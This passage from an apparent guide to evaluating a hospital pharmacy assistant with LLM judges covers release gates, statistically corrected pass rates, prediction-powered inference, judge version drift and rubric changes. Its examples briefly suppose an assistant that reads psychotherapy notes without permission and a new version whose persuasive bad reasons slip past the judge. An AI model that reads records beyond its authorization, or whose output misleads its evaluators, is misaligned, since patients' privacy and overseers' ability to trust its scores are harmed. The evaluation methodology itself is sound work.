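
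The groups should be based on facts such as kidney function or ward, not on the judge's scores. Choosing answers with borderline scores for review can miss omissions that the judge doesn't detect, because those omissions won't make a score borderline. Li found that choosing outputs this way detected the fall in quality only at nearly 90% of the cost of having the expensive judge score everything, compared with about a third of that cost for better methods.

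### Sending disagreements to people

Disagreements between evaluators are a good place to look for faults. If code confirms that a quotation matches its source but the judge finds that the passage doesn't support the dose, a pharmacist should read the answer and the source. The same applies when two judges disagree, or when a reviewer rejects a sampled answer that the judge passed. Reviewing disagreements won't uncover errors that the evaluators share. Such errors could be common, since the judges in the Rwandan study agreed with one another much more than with clinicians.

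Rechecking only the disagreements also makes the judge look better than it is. When a senior pharmacist settles a dispute between the judge and a reviewer, changing the reviewer's grade can only turn a disagreement into an agreement. The senior pharmacist should therefore also recheck a random sample of the cases where the judge and the reviewer agreed, without knowing which cases were disputed. The hospital should keep the disputed cases it adds to its reading list out of the random sample, because they are harder than average.

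### Gates and scores

A gate is a check whose failure blocks a release or an answer, whatever the other results are. A score measures a quality the hospital wants more of, such as clear reasons, and a strength in one score can reasonably offset a weakness in another.

Averaging all the scores removes this distinction. Suppose an assistant opens psychotherapy notes without permission on every request, so it scores 0 out of 100 for authorization, but it scores 98 on each of the other six requirements. Its average is 84, the same as an assistant that scores 84 on all seven.

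Even when authorization has a large weight, better style can offset violations. If authorization counts for half of the total and style for a tenth, one violation in every 100 requests lowers the total by half a point, and a five-point improvement in style offsets that loss. aarontay's *Better AI Search Rubrics*, a blog post on evaluating search tools for libraries, likewise favors a minimum threshold over an extremely high weight. In its example, a tool that scores below 2 out of 3 for finding relevant material fails regardless of its total.

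A failed check can block a single answer or the whole version, depending on whether withholding the answer prevents the harm. Code can withhold an answer with an excessive dose before the pharmacist sees it, so the version can still be released despite a few such answers. An unauthorized read has already happened by the time the answer is ready, so it should block the whole version.

Too many gates will block good versions. If each of 20 independent gates wrongly fails a good version 2% of the time, at least one will do so in about a third of releases. The hospital should reserve gates for failures that no improvement elsewhere would make acceptable. If a version fails a gate, someone should read the case that caused the failure and override the gate only if the check was wrong. For a gate based on an estimated rate, the limit should apply to the worse end of the confidence interval rather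 than the estimate, because otherwise a version could pass by luck on a small sample.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Scoring the assistant requires an estimate of how many of its answers are good. Suppose the judge also grades whether the assistant's reasons let a pharmacist check the dose quickly. The judge grades all 10,000 answers on this criterion and passes 92%. Pharmacists grade a random sample of 400 of the same answers.

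| | Pharmacists: good | Pharmacists: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 330 | 38 | 368 |
| Judge fails | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| Total | 337 | 63 | 400 |

The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, here 330 of 337, or 0.98. Its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails, here 25 of 63, or 0.40. Sensitivity is 1 minus the false fail rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false pass rate.

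The judge's passes are a mixture of good answers that it rightly passed and bad ones that it missed:

pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For this judge, the corrected figure is (0.92 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.38, or about 0.84. A hospital that requires 90% would release the assistant based on the raw figure of 92%, but not based on the corrected 84%.

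The denominator is Youden's J, the statistic used earlier to compare refusals. Multiplying a real difference by J gives the difference in the judge's pass rate, so with a J of 0.38, a ten-point improvement in the true rate raises the pass rate by only 3.8 points. This judge would pass 60% of answers even if all of them were bad.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. It requires the judge to do better than chance, so that J is above zero, and to have the same two error rates on the new answers as on the graded ones. It also treats the human grades as correct, so if the pharmacists overlook bad reasons, the corrected figure will be too high. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that noise in human annotations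 can also carry over into the judges.

The two error rates are themselves uncertain. The specificity comes from only 63 bad answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.52. Putting those two values into the formula gives true rates of 78% and 88%. Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainty in the pass rate and both error rates:

variance = [P(1 − P)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/b + T² × Se(1 − Se)/g] / J²

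Here P is the pass rate, T is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of judged answers, and b and g are the numbers of bad and good answers in the graded set. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, or about 6 points for this judge. Judging more answers would barely reduce it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 human grades.

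The pharmacists' grades alone give 337 good answers in 400, or 84%, with a margin of 3.6 points, so the hospital would get a more precise result by ignoring the judge. This is a common problem. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none would have given a more precise result than human grades alone. Claude Opus 4.6 came close, and GPT-4.1-mini did beat human grades alone on an easier benchmark. By their formula, when 84% of answers are good, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right about 90% of the time for the correction to be worth using.

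The formula's advantage is that it works even when the share of bad answers differs between the graded set and the new answers. The hospital could therefore use older grades, or add extra bad answers to the graded set to measure specificity better. But the judge must be equally likely to catch a bad answer in either set, which is doubtful if the extra ones are invented.

### Prediction-powered inference

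Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the same data in a different way. It starts with the judge's pass rate on all the answers and subtracts the gap between the judge and people on a random sample that both have graded:

estimate = judge's rate on all answers − (judge's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

In the example, this is 92% − (92% − 84%) = 84%. The pharmacists' grades alone give the same estimate, because the judge's pass rate happened to be the same in the sample as overall. Another random sample might contain easier answers, with the judge passing 94% and the pharmacists 86%. Human grades alone would then give 86%, but PPI would still give 92% − (94% − 86%) = 84%, because it uses the judge's higher pass rate on the sample to correct for the easier answers.

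The margin depends on how much the gap varies from answer to answer. The gap is 1 when the judge passes a bad answer, −1 when it fails a good one, and 0 when it agrees with the pharmacists. Across the 400 answers, its variance is 0.107, while the variance of the pharmacists' grades is 0.133. The 95% margins are therefore

- PPI: 1.96 × √(0.074/10,000 + 0.107/400) = 3.2 points
- human grades alone: 1.96 × √(0.133/400) = 3.6 points

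The 0.074 is the variance of the judge's verdicts, which hardly matters after division by 10,000. The verdicts have narrowed the margin by less than half a point.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe PPI++, a tuned version of PPI that gives a weak judge less weight and reduces the margin here to 3.1 points. They also prove that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than the correction formula if the graded answers are a random sample.

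Suppose the hospital violated that condition by choosing the 400 graded answers so that half were bad. The judge would pass 60% of the bad ones and fail 2% of the good ones, so the gap would be 29 points and PPI would estimate the true rate at 63%. Reweighting the graded answers to match their shares in the full set would fix this, as long as the hospital knows how it chose them. It should also choose them before looking at any results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods assume the selection doesn't depend on earlier human judgments, though newer ones relax this assumption.

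### How many human grades a judge can save

A simple rule predicts the saving. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with plenty of judged answers, tuned PPI cuts the number of human grades needed by about the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this is

saving = T(1 − T) × J² / [P(1 − P)]

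For the invented judge, the saving is 0.133 × 0.38² / 0.074, or about 26%. The table compares it with two real judges.

| Judge | Squared correlation with people | Human grades needed to match 400 without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on chatbot comparisons | 0.03 | 387 |
| The invented judge | 0.26 | 296 |
| The judge of surgical patients' questions | 0.70 | 119 |

The first row comes from *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18, so using it as a judge would save almost no human review. The last row applies the formula to the Mayo Clinic study described earlier.

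An automated judge reduces human grading less when bad answers are rare, which is when the hospital would most like help. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 cuts the number of human grades needed by 53% if 16% of answers are bad, but by only 18% if 2% are. At 2%, most of the judge's flags are false alarms.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of removing its bias can cut the number of human grades needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and appeared only when the best models judged much weaker ones. The surgical judge fits this pattern, since it matched the physicians on 93% of answers while the assistant gave a good answer 72% of the time. A hospital that builds its assistant on the strongest available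 model may have no better model to use as the judge, but it can still give the judge information the assistant lacks, such as a pharmacist's list of necessary facts.

Leaving out human grades altogether is worse. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems using a language-model metric alone. The resulting 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human grades through PPI brought coverage close to 95%. The paper also found that the usual PPI test could give too many false positives when there were few human grades. The margins above are therefore more reliable for 400 grades than for 40, and a handful of omissions needs an exact interval like the one for 3 in 150.

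### Comparing two versions

A judge's error rates may change with the version it grades. Suppose the pass rate rises from 92% to 94% with the next version. If the judge's specificity is still 0.40, the corrected rate rises from 84% to 89%. But if the new version writes its bad reasons more persuasively and specificity drops to 0.25, the corrected rate falls from 84% to 83%, so the assistant has become slightly worse.

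*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports errors like this. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI with separate human grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

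Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a reason not to share error rates between models, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in J wasn't statistically significant, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

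According to Dorner and colleagues, even an automated judge that agrees with people 94% of the time can misstate a system's score by up to 6 points in either direction, so it can be trusted to rank two versions only if their scores differ by more than 12 points.

Pharmacists should therefore grade some answers from both versions, preferably to the same questions. In the translation data that Gao and colleagues studied, giving the two systems different inputs increased the variance of human comparisons by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

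The hospital should also specify which questions a score covers. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 introduction to its guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because it also accounts for chance in which questions were included in the set. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the fixed set but not on all similar questions. The pharmacy assistant's margins are for the second kind of accuracy, so they apply to future questions like the 10,000 replayed ones, but not to questions from a children's ward that starts using the assistant next month.

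### A one-page release decision

In this invented example, the hospital writes its release rules before it sees any results. Both the coded checks and the omission judge will screen live answers. Two reviewers together caught 78% of the seeded errors, so the hospital divides the omission rates they found by 0.78 to account for the errors they missed.

| Requirement | Rule | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
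| Unauthorized reads | Gate: none | None in 300 permission tests or 10,000 replayed questions | Pass |
| Answers withheld by code or the judge | Gate: at most 5% | 300 of 10,000 (3%) | Pass |
| Serious omissions, clearance of 30 or more | Gate: upper limit of 6% | 1.9% (0.4% to 5.5%) | Pass |
| Serious omissions, clearance below 30 | Gate: upper limit of 6% | 13% (6% to 23%) | Fail |
| Reasons that let a pharmacist check the dose | Score: lower limit of 80% | 84% (81% to 87%) | Pass |

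Below the table, the page records the decision:

> The assistant will be released for patients with a creatinine clearance of 30 or more in the last 48 hours, and will return "no recommendation" for all others. The chief pharmacist owns this decision, which lapses if the assistant, the judge or either one's instructions change. The score was estimated by prediction-powered inference (PPI) from 10,000 judge verdicts and a random sample of 400 pharmacist grades. The raw pass rate was 92%, and the judge had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.40.

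The restriction is easy to enforce because code can look up the kidney result. If the hospital had pooled the two groups, it would have estimated an omission rate of 2.5% and probably released the assistant for everyone. The 6% limit is a judgment that can't be derived from the statistics. It depends on how often pharmacists would overlook the same facts without the assistant, and on how likely they are to find them in the record when the assistant omits them.

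The note on the score covers most of what Fiedler wants in such reports: whether the figure is raw or corrected, where the human grades came from, and how good the judge is. Without the note, a reader might compare this release's 84% with the last release's uncorrected 90% and conclude that the assistant had gotten worse.

Human review accounts for most of the cost. The pharmacists graded 200 flagged answers, 300 passing answers for omissions, and 400 answers for the quality of their reasons. At ten minutes each, that takes 150 hours, or 300 with two reviewers per answer. If the hospital can't afford this, it should first reduce the 400 grades for reasons, since unclear reasons do less harm than missing facts. With only 100 of those grades, the score's margin of error would double to about 6 points, and 84% would no longer be enough to show that the true rate is above 80%.

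Before the restriction can be lifted, the developers have to fix the omissions for patients with poor kidney function and test the assistant on new cases from that group. They have already seen the ten omissions the reviewers found, so if the assistant passed those cases, it would show only that they had fixed those ten.

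## Versioning evaluator instructions with the system

The hospital's release decision lapses if the assistant, the judge or either one's instructions change, because the scores behind it apply only to one version of the assistant graded by one set of evaluators. Another judge or rubric could give the same saved answers a different score. If a score moves after a team replaces its judge, the team can't tell from the score whether the new judge is more accurate, whether it has different biases, or whether the program that reads its verdicts handled them differently. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

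Each score therefore applies to a specific system version and evaluator version. The evaluator version covers the judge model, the evaluator instructions, the code for the automated checks and the reviewers' training. The hospital can directly compare results from the same evaluator version. To compare results from different evaluator versions, it first has to grade some of the same answers with both.

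### What to record with each result

Here is an invented record for one score in the hospital's release decision:

```text
RESULT      Reasons let a pharmacist check the dose: 84% (81% to 87%)
            Raw judge pass rate 92%, corrected with 400 pharmacist grades

SYSTEM      Assistant version 7
Model       assistant-model-2026-09-14, temperature 0
Prompt      version 31, fingerprint 9f2c
Tools       record reader 4.2, guideline search 2.0
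Documents   guideline library of 16 November, formulary edition 18

TEST CASES  Replay set 5, 10,000 questions; answers saved as 7-R5

EVALUATORS  Evaluator version 4
Code        coded checks 2.6, verdict parser 1.3
Judge       judge-model-2026-08-02, temperature 0, one run per answer
Prompt      version 12, fingerprint 41be
Rubric      version 6
Verdicts    9,996 read at the first attempt, 4 after a rerun
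Reviewers   6 ward pharmacists, guidelines version 5, trained 9 November
```

The model names include dates because a provider can move a general name, such as "latest", to a new model without notice. A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing even a comma produces a different code. Comparing fingerprints reveals edits made without updating the version number. The documents belong in the record because a new guideline can change the assistant's answers even if the model and prompt stay the same.

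Yang, Hou and Yang had trouble because they didn't have a line like the one about verdicts. In one experiment, pairs of judges debated before deciding, and measured accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But when the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded "A", and it didn't log how often this happened. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the gain came from the debate.

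The hospital should also keep the answers and every raw verdict, and never overwrite them. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Zhu found that new versions of a judge's prompt caused large shifts in the scores of identical saved outputs. Zhu advises against pooling results from different judge prompts.

*MOSS* (2026), a system that monitors search and recommendations, adds a line to a permanent file after every run. The line includes the time, the judge's identity, the mean and median scores, and the share of results that triggered an alert. The software compares each run with earlier ones, partly to detect when a provider has changed a model without changing its name. But a fall in the mean could come from a change in either the judge or the product.

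### Changing one side at a time

The simplest protection is to change only the system or only the evaluators between two measurements. If the hospital wants to introduce assistant version 8 and evaluator version 5, it can first test version 8 with the old evaluators and then replace the evaluators.

Some events change both the assistant and its evaluator. When the formulary lowers a dose limit, the hospital has to update the assistant's library and the coded dose check. It can still separate the effects by running the new check on saved answers before it updates the library. Since those answers haven't changed, any that passed the old check but fail the new one fail because of the new limit. A shared model causes a similar problem. The Mayo Clinic's surgical assistant and its judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so an update to that model could have changed both.

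### What a judge update can do

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether a newer judge is a stricter version of the old one. They compared versions across three open-weight updates (Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2). Because the weights were open, they could freeze each version exactly. The old and new versions scored the same machine-learning research proposals, and Zhang and Yang fixed their main analyses in advance.

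The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma's average score hardly changed, but the new version was much stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and more lenient on those they had rated highest. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of failure because each needs a different remedy. The examples in this table are invented.

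| Failure | What happens | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted scale | Scores move together and keep their order | Explanations that scored 4 now score 3 | Convert old scores to the new scale |
| Changed order | Some answers overtake others | Short explanations now beat thorough ones | Regrade old answers with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Lost resolution | Nearly every answer gets the same score | Clear and confused explanations both score 4 | Don't use the new judge |

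Converting old scores to the new judge's scale can't account for changes in how the judge ranks explanations. If two explanations both scored 4 under the old judge and now score 3 and 5, no formula based only on the old score can produce both new ones. Even for Qwen, where the change was mostly a shift in scale, a conversion could correct the average but explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores had moved.

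The Mistral case is worrying because most routine checks would have missed it. The average score rose, which could have been mistaken for an improvement in the proposals. The program read every verdict without errors, and the judge wrote a specific explanation for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old version did. It went wrong when it turned its reading into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread, and the same judge's scores didn't collapse when it graded computer code. A hospital therefore can't rely on another team's good results with a judge, or on its own results with a different prompt.

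Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version grades anything important. Both versions score a small set of examples that includes known good and known flawed ones. The team then asks three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge give more than half of the examples the same score, or score good and flawed ones less than 0.30 standard deviations apart? If so, don't use it.
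2. Do the two versions' rankings differ by more than repeated runs of the same version do? If so, regrade or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions? If so, convert the scores.

They set these limits after seeing some of their data, then tried the audit on two newer pairs of judges. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's pro model was more lenient than its flash model. The audit recommended converting the scores for both pairs. In a larger check, the two GPT versions disagreed on 32.7% of decisions, compared with 12.5% in the audit, so the small sample had understated the change. Conversion reduced the disagreement to 19.1%.

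These two trials applied only the limits in the first and third questions. On the audit examples, the rank agreement between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for repeated runs of a single version. Under the second question, the team should have regraded, and Qwen would have failed that question too. The audit, if read literally, would seldom recommend conversion alone, so a hospital that has saved its answers should plan to regrade them after every judge update.

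### Updates that move scores in both directions

Sunkavalli's (2026) audit of essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters*, found the same unpredictability in commercial models. It had 12 judges grade 977 Brazilian student essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The panel allowed five comparisons between an older and a newer model.

| Update | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
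| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. Two successive updates of Claude Sonnet moved scores in opposite directions, so a team can't predict the next change from the last one. A school that changed from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see scores fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. Adjusting each version with 100 human-graded essays removed the false decline on average, though a single adjustment could still be off by about 13 points in either direction.

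Correlation with human grades, the usual measure of a judge's quality, would not have shown how harsh each judge was. The 12 judges had similar correlations, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the average scores of the harshest and the most lenient judge were 219 points apart.

A small test can detect most of these changes if both versions grade the same essays. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli's test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus required about 100 essays. A hospital should therefore choose a sample large enough to detect the smallest change that would affect a decision.

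The old version may also become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when its provider restricted it as a legacy model. A hospital has to compare the two judges while both are available, or use an open-weight judge and keep a copy. The audit covers essays and one hosting service, so the sizes of these changes may not apply to clinical answers.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

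A team can plan for an announced update, but a provider may also change a judge without notice. The hospital would then see scores on new answers change without knowing whether the assistant or the judge was responsible. Li uses an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs with frozen human grades, to tell which. A new version of the assistant can't alter old outputs, so if the judge starts grading the anchors differently, the judge has changed.

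The method works like this:

1. Before monitoring starts, people grade the anchors. The judge grades them too, and the team records the average gap between its scores and theirs.
2. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor after every five new answers.
3. One alarm tracks whether the gap on the anchors has changed. Another tracks whether quality on new answers has fallen.
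4. A rule compares the timing of the two alarms and attributes the change to the judge or the system.

The anchor alarm uses a running tally that starts at 1. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, each rescored anchor gives a gap

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

To look for a stricter judge, the team multiplies the tally by

1 + λ × (baseline gap − g)

where λ sets how strongly each anchor counts and depends only on earlier results. A tally with the sign reversed looks for a more lenient judge. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals the baseline on average, so the multiplier averages 1 and the tally has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality, a result from probability theory, then limits the chance that the tally ever reaches 100 to 1 in 100. A rubric with five criteria needs ten tallies, two for each, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often the team looks.

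Suppose the judge's scores on one criterion drop by 0.10, which lowers g by 0.05. If λ is 1 and every rescore shows exactly that drop, each anchor multiplies the tally by about 1.05, and the tally passes 100 after 95 anchors. At one anchor per five answers, that takes 475 answers, or about half a week at the pharmacy.

An ordinary significance test lacks this protection when a team repeats it after every new result. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chances accumulate. In Li's simulations, repeated tests raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the tallies.

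The rule also has to allow for a race between the alarms. A stricter judge lowers the scores of new answers as well, so the system alarm may go off before the anchors have provided enough evidence. Li therefore waits for a set number of further answers before blaming the system. With a wait of 300, the verdicts are:

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither goes off | No change found |
| The anchor alarm goes off first, alone, or within 300 answers after the system alarm | The judge changed |
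| The system alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within 300 answers | The system changed |

Li tested this with two real changes to a judge, using 200 anchors. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, but this was an easy test, because a more lenient judge raises scores and the system alarm responds only when scores fall.

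The second change was a harder test because the judge was told to grade more strictly. With the 300-answer wait, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. In half of these runs, the system had also become worse. In such cases the method reports only the judge, so the team has to check the system again after fixing the judge.

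The method works only if the anchor set is large enough and the judge rescores it often enough. With 50 anchors and one rescore per 20 answers, it detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 7% of runs. It wrongly attributed a simulated shift toward strictness to the system in 48 of 60 runs. The runs also reuse the same data and two changes, so 60 successes out of 60 don't show that the method would detect 60 different updates.

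Anchors also go out of date. If a new guideline changes the right dose, a judge that follows it will disagree with the old human grades and appear to have drifted. The hospital would have to regrade those anchors and calculate a new baseline. Li's anchor alarm also pools all topics, so it could miss a change in the judge that affects only questions about children.

Anchors can't show when an unchanged judge grades new kinds of answers badly. This is also judge drift, because the judge agrees with people less often. If the hospital opens a children's ward, its judge may grade the old anchors perfectly and still misgrade answers about infant doses. Only fresh human grades would reveal this, and the hospital already collects some for prediction-powered inference.

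### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers may change their standards even when the system and their instructions stay the same. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that helped them write checks for a language model's outputs. As the practitioners graded outputs, they redefined some criteria and added others, which the researchers call criteria drift. Several went back to change earlier grades. One participant, who had chosen criteria before grading any outputs, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more outputs before choosing criteria.

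The study was small and its model is now old, but the problem comes from reviewers learning what can go wrong as they grade. A pharmacist may not think to require a date for the next kidney test until she sees an answer that says only "monitor kidney function". Her first 50 grades and her last 50 may then follow different rules. The hospital should let reviewers revise the rubric during their practice round and then freeze it.

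Disagreements between people and language models can show which criteria need revising. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with experts on a 21-item checklist for the reporting quality of research studies. One item covered whether a paper reported the number of cases in each group "for all models tested", meaning the statistical models in the paper. The language models often marked this item yes after finding the numbers for only some of the statistical models, while the experts marked it no. The researchers split the item into one question about the final model and another about all the models.

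They also replaced vague terms with things a reader could observe, removed conditional follow-up questions, and limited items to information a paper could reasonably be expected to report. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, rose from 0.41 to about 0.60.

Clearer wording explains only part of that rise. The researchers also dropped several items that had caused trouble, which raises agreement even if the remaining items stay the same. For the original set of papers, they matched old human answers to the new questions instead of asking experts again. The hospital could also raise agreement by deleting "advice suits this patient", the criterion its judge handles worst, but its evaluation would then miss the most dangerous answers.

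### Prompt updates that help and then hurt

A team can also let software rewrite the judge's prompt whenever people disagree with its grades. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues tested this in *PromptOps* (2026) on online-shopping chatbot conversations that people had graded from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. Each run contained 500 conversation turns and gave the software six opportunities to update the prompt. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations.

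One method rewrote only the rubric. In the runs where low scores came first, a version of it with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge had an average error 58% smaller than that of a prompt nobody updated, as measured before the change. Its error was 12% larger than the unchanged prompt's immediately after the change, but 25% smaller by the end. The updates may have fitted the rubric too closely to recent conversations, though Kleinkop and colleagues did not establish the cause. Most of the methods they tested recovered only part of their earlier advantage.

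Updating sooner, in response to errors in the latest 20 turns rather than on a fixed schedule, reduced one rubric method's average error from 0.53 to 0.47 points. But the experiment supplied a human grade for every turn immediately, which would not be feasible in a hospital. Frequent updates also make scores harder to compare over time. Six updates can produce seven evaluator versions within 500 answers, and a trend line across them would mix changes in the chatbot with changes in the rubric.

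Edits to the assistant's own prompt carry the same risk. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general rules to the prompts of two small models. In the worst case, the number of one model's answers that met the citation and content requirements fell from 26 of 30 to 9. Stricter instructions about output format, however, helped both models extract data. After any edit, a team should therefore rerun the whole test set, including the cases that already worked.

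### Changing over to new instructions

When the hospital deliberately changes its evaluator instructions, it can measure the effect directly:

1. Freeze the new instructions, give them a version number and write down the reason for the change.
2. Take a random sample of saved answers from the current assistant, and add the anchor set.
3. Grade all of them under the old and the new instructions.
4. Have pharmacists grade some of them by the new criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts.
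5. Read the answers whose verdicts changed.
6. Report both scores for the random sample, then start a new baseline.

The hospital needs to rerun the old instructions in the third step, because the judge's model may have changed since it first graded those answers. Some verdicts will still differ by chance. If the old judge is no longer available, the hospital can use the judge's saved verdicts but should note this in the report.

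Pharmacists have to grade again because their old grades were based on the old criterion. The hospital needs the new grades to validate the judge on the revised criterion, as it did before first using the judge. It also needs new human grades for the anchors, whose frozen grades follow the old rubric.

Reading the changed verdicts shows whether the revision worked as intended. If the team wanted to catch missing dates but half of the new failures concern the length of the explanation, the wording should be revised again. Zhu recommends deciding beforehand what would make the team go back to the old prompt.

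### A fall from 88% to 81%

Suppose the hospital rewrites the criterion its reviewers disagreed on, "state the monitoring needed", to require both the test and the date. In the same month, it moves from version 7 of the assistant to version 8, and the reported pass rate falls from 88% to 81%. This drop makes the new version look much worse, though the rubric change may have caused some or all of it.

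The hospital has saved both versions' answers to the same 1,000 questions, so it grades each set under both rubrics.

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 88% | 82% |
| Version 8 | 87% | 81% |

Version 7's answers are the same in both columns, so its fall from 88% to 82% comes entirely from the change in rubric. Under the new rubric, version 8 scores one point lower than version 7. The rubric change therefore accounts for 6 points of the 7-point fall, and the system change accounts for 1.

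Both parts have a margin of error. If b answers changed from pass to fail and c changed from fail to pass among n answers, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose 70 of version 7's 1,000 answers changed from pass to fail under the new rubric, and 10 changed from fail to pass. That is a net fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. Between versions 7 and 8, 90 questions changed from pass to fail and 80 from fail to pass. That is a net fall of 1 point, with a margin of error of 2.6 points, so the hospital can't tell whether version 8 is worse.

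The split can depend on which rubric is used. If version 8 had scored 84% under the old rubric, the change in the system would account for 4 of the 7 points under that rubric but only 1 under the new one. This could happen if version 8 left out monitoring in some answers where version 7 had mentioned it without a date. The old rubric would penalize only version 8 for those answers, while the new one would fail both versions. The hospital should then publish all four figures, because no single division of the 7 points would be right.

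A release limit also applies only to the rubric it was set for. If the hospital had required 85%, both versions would fail under the new rubric, including the one its pharmacists already use. The hospital may need a new limit, based on how many missing dates the wards can tolerate. The chart of past scores has a break after the old 88%, and the new baseline starts at 82% for version 7.

Sometimes a change can't wait for this comparison. If pharmacists discover that the judge is approving overdoses, the hospital should correct the judge's instructions the same day and mark the new scores as provisional. If it has kept the old instructions, it can grade the saved answers under both versions the following week.
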